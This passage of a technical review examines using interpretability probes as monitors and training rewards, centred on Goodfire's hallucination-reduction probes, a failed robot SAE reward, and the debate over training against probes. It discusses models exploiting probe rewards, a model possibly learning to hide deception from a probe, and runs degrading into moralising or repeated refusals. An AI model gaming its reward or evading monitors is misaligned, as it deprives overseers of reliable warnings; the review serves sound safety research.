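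The team chose a different range of steps for each of the three synthetic datasets, so a developer would need labelled examples to set up the detector for a new generator. They also did not compare the detector with a model that looks at the finished image, which for hands would only have to count fingers. ArtifactReward, the image judge from the work on reward hacking, is the kind of model the variance would have to outperform. The variance has one advantage over such models: a generator could stop before finishing a bad image. On the shapes, the useful steps ended with about 700 of the 1,000 remaining.

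Whether mode interpolation explains extra fingers is less certain. For the shapes, the evidence that the model interpolates in its internal representations is a two-dimensional plot of activations, and such plots can distort the distances between points. Kamb and Ganguli's theory, in which excessive locality causes such errors, would also predict pictures with two squares, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. High variance could be a useful warning under either one.

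### Signs of a memorised image

The variance test would probably miss the opposite failure, in which a generator copies a training picture. A copy lies exactly on a training example, so the predicted image should settle early and stay the same, and the test would rate it highly even if it violated copyright.

Other internal signals should be more useful. If a prompt triggers a memorised picture, different starting noise will often lead to the same image, so a developer could run the first few steps from several random starts and compare the predicted images. Close agreement would suggest memorisation, although a prompt for a national flag would also give similar images without copying any particular photograph. Comparing the finished images instead takes more computation but requires no access to the model's internal state. To detect copying of a single region, either test would have to compare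 the images part by part.

A detector could also monitor the weights that NeMo and Wanda select, but these can differ between prompts for the same picture, so a fixed list could miss some of those prompts. Anyone with the training data can search it for the closest match to a finished image. To be useful, an internal detector would have to be faster than that search or catch copies that the search misses.

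## Using a generator's own features as a training reward

A probe that detects a failure can also score outputs during training. The developer rewards the generator for outputs that the probe rates well, which avoids training a separate reward model. This is most useful for behaviour that is hard to check, such as making factual claims in a biography, which take a person or a language model with web search to verify, whereas a program can test code in seconds. Preventative steering with persona vectors also uses a concept's direction during training, but it changes the activations rather than the reward. *SAEPO* (2026) uses a frozen SAE to assign credit to each token of an answer.

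### Four probes for invented facts

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion parameters, to invent fewer facts. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Their prompts came from LongFact++, a dataset by Obeso and colleagues, who had used hallucination probes only as monitors. The new method uses four probes, each a small attention-based network instead of a linear classifier:

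- The localisation probe finds each stretch of text that makes one checkable claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is invented.
- The retraction probe grades an attempt to withdraw a claim.
- The correction probe grades an attempt to replace a claim with the right fact.

The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Gemma. Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 prompts, and Gemini extracted about 5 million claims from them. Gemini checked each claim twice by web search, and the team kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. About 23% of the claims were unsupported. Gemma then had to maintain, retract or correct each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim. The two reward probes learned to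 predict these grades.

The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out labelled claims. Live use is harder because the localisation probe has to find the claims, and both probes read the activations of a model that training has changed. In live use, the monitoring system had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so about one in seven alarms was false and the system missed 44% of the hallucinations.

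### From probe scores to a better policy

Each round of reinforcement learning has five steps:

1. The policy, which starts as a copy of Gemma, writes long answers.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answers, and the first two probes use its activations to flag doubtful claims.
3. The policy receives each flagged claim in a separate context and makes 32 attempts to deal with it.
4. The frozen copy reads each attempt, and the retraction or correction probe scores it.
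5. Training makes attempts more likely if they score above the average for that claim.

The frozen Gemma also judges the attempts in words. An unreadable attempt gets −0.2, and a vague one gets 0. Otherwise, if $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the scores from the correction and retraction probes, the usual rewards are

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \mathrm{clip}(p_c), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\;\mathrm{clip}(p_r - \lambda)$$

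where clip limits a value to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retracting is easier than correcting, so $\lambda$ keeps the policy from retracting everything. It starts at 0 and changes after each round by $0.2(\hat r - 0.4)$, where $\hat r$ is the share of valid attempts that are retractions. Suppose a retraction scores 0.90 and a correction scores 0.57. At first, the retraction earns 0.585 and wins. If 70% of attempts are retractions, $\lambda$ rises to 0.06. The same retraction then earns 0.546, and the correction wins.

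The probes are still used after training. While the finished policy writes, the first two probes read its activations and flag claims. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 candidate responses. A majority vote decides whether to retract, correct or maintain the claim, and a reward probe picks the best candidate of the winning type. If that candidate is a correction or retraction, the system inserts it right after the claim, and the policy continues from there.

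### What the 58% measures

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma running without probes, on 999 held-out LongFact++ prompts graded by Gemini. The next table shows the 58% recalculated from their detailed results, averaged over three training runs.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction added |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
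| With corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims that these resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Running the trained weights without the probes would give only the 10% reduction. The largest part of the overall reduction comes from how inserted corrections affect the text that follows. An early correction can prevent later claims that would have built on the error, and it may also make the model more cautious.

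But the 10% understates what training contributes, because training also taught the policy to write better corrections. Applying the paper's formula to its results with one candidate per claim gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Without probes | With probes and inserted corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0% | 31% |
| Trained policy | 10% | 57% |

More than half of the total reduction therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning, and choosing among 32 candidates adds only about one point. Reinforcement learning also did better than supervised fine-tuning on the probes' training data; the fine-tuning reached 39% with the probes in one run.

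Without insertions, the trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the text, for example by causing the model to write that the court case it was describing did not exist.

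The trained policy also changes almost every flagged claim, even the true ones. Before training, Gemma kept 29–44% of the true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake. The reward encourages these changes because a readable, specific correction earns at least 0.1 even when the original claim was true. The full system resolves about 3.1 false claims per answer and wrongly changes 0.9 true ones. The 58% already subtracts these wrong changes, but a reader of medical or legal answers may care more about a true statement being withdrawn than about a small error being left in.

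### Cost against a judge model

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost \$344,064. This is the price of one search for each of 32,768 attempts per step, at \$35 per thousand searches. Computing time for their probes cost \$3,818 over the same steps, about one-ninetieth as much.

The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked claims in batches of ten, twice each, and then graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price and with one search per request, this labelling would cost roughly \$58,000. With that cost included, a first training run would be about five or six times cheaper than using Gemini directly. Later runs could reuse the probes and approach the full saving.

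A simpler alternative to the probes was to have Gemma grade its own attempts from 1 to 10. To compare the two, the team had the untrained model write 256 candidates for each flagged claim. Candidates chosen by the probes resolved 34% of the real hallucinations, compared with 22% for those chosen by Gemma's written grades. This suggests that Gemma's activations contain information that is missing from its written grades. However, the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, and Gemma was not, so that training may explain some of the gap.

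### A reward that rose without success

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 robot-control paper, reports a case where a feature-based reward failed. It studied Octo-Base, a diffusion model that generates short sequences of robot movements, in the SimplerEnv simulator. Some SAE features tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with the outcome. The experiment generated several candidate sequences at a time and chose the one with the highest SAE reward, without any training.

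The chosen sequences had much higher SAE rewards than random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four trials. Choosing sequences at random or by random features also succeeded in one of four. Octo's normal procedure succeeded in all four trials, and the experiment's own sampling code, without reranking, succeeded in three.

The result is weak evidence that SAE rewards do harm. There were only four trials, all in cases where Octo normally succeeds, so the reranking could not improve on it. The result does show that a developer could see this reward rise and wrongly conclude that the robot was improving.

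### Correlates and causes of success

A feature can predict success without causing it, just as a probe can predict refusal from a layer that does not compute it. The feature causes success only if strengthening it makes success more likely.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 90% of the right answers have a confident tone, compared with 20% of the wrong ones. Selecting only the confident answers raises accuracy from 50% to 82%. But if training teaches the model to sound confident every time and changes nothing else, accuracy stays at 50%, and tone no longer helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that their feature mainly tracks whether a solution is complete. Using such a feature as a reward would likewise favor finishing a solution over reasoning well.

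*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, reports such a gap in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. A probe recognised correct arithmetic solutions with an AUROC of 0.98, and using it to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in a random direction. Training the model with the probe as the reward lowered accuracy by 25 points, because the model learned stylistic habits that had previously correlated with correct answers.

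A feature can also change a model's behavior without making it succeed more often. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that amplifying certain features made a robot lift a bowl 0.9 cm higher but did not reliably change how often it completed the task.

A good reward needs a score that training can raise only by improving the outcome, even if the score doesn't track a feature that causes success inside the model. A simple first test is to select outputs by the score and measure the outcome independently. The robot reward failed this test. The hallucination probes passed, since the untrained Gemma resolved 34% of flagged hallucinations when the probes selected from 256 candidates, up from 17% with one candidate. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe also passed, but training on it still failed. Selection only chooses among answers the model already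 gives, while training can produce new ones that exploit the probe's errors. The test can therefore rule out a bad reward but can't establish that a reward is safe to train on.

### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Even if the reward works, the developer may lose a monitor by using it. Suppose a probe detects deceptive reasoning and training penalises whatever the probe flags. The generator might stop deceiving, or it might continue in a form that the probe cannot detect. Either change would lower the penalty, and the developer may be unable to tell which occurred. Some critics call such training "the most forbidden technique" and argue that developers should never train on interpretability signals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) attributes this view to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and argues against it.

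Goodfire's post on the hallucination work, *Features as Rewards*, responds by pointing to the pipeline's design. During training, the probes read a frozen copy of Gemma, so the training signal cannot directly alter the activations they read, and the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. The reward comes from the retraction and correction probes, while the two monitoring probes only select which claims to work on.

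The team also checked whether the probes still worked after training. When the reward probes chose among candidates, 55.3% of correctly flagged hallucinations were fixed or retracted using the trained policy's activations, and 55.5% using the original model's. The detailed results include a more direct check on the monitor, which caught 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% afterwards, without insertions and with Gemini deciding what counted as a hallucination. If the policy had learned to hide hallucinations from the monitor, that share should have fallen.

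This is good evidence that the monitor still worked after this run, which lasted 360 steps on one model. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation could change the result. The frozen copy also doesn't prevent training from producing text that exploits the probes' mistakes.

Experiments in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) suggest that training against a probe can make that probe unreliable, although a newly fitted probe usually still detects the concept. Fel and colleagues also work at Goodfire. The finding is less reassuring for concepts that are hard to label, because fitting a new probe requires new labels. Web search can supply labels for facts, and toxicity is easy to recognise in text. For deception, though, a developer may have no other reliable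 way to find the cases that the old probe now misses.

The critics' argument is therefore strongest where a probe is the only way to detect a dangerous behaviour, because using that probe as a reward could leave the developer with no warning. For invented facts, which other methods can check, the risk is much smaller and the measured benefit is substantial.

### Safeguards for a practitioner

1. Keep some probes out of training. Fit at least one probe on separate data, and never use it for the reward or to choose between versions of the model. If the reward probe reports 60% fewer faults and the held-out probe reports 10% fewer, the policy has probably learned to exploit the reward probe. Check the held-out probe against fresh labels too, since training can also affect its accuracy.

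2. Compute the reward from the original model's activations. Store the original weights and run the probes on them throughout training. This protects the activations behind the score, but it does not stop the policy from finding text that the probe overrates.

3. Use independent graders. Gemini labelled the training data for Goodfire's probes and also graded the final results, so an error that Gemini makes consistently could count as an improvement. The team checked over 500 labels by hand, which reduces this risk. A different model with web search, plus people checking a random sample, would reduce it further. The graders should also count true claims that the policy wrongly changes.

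4. Set a stopping rule before training starts. Stop if the reward keeps rising while the independent grade stays flat, if the held-out probe's accuracy falls below a chosen level, or if refusals become too common. In long runs with a frozen scorer, Fel and colleagues found that answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals that still received low harmfulness scores. Goodfire's policy invented no fewer facts at step 360 than at step 300, although its corrections were still improving, so the rule should say which of these results matters more.
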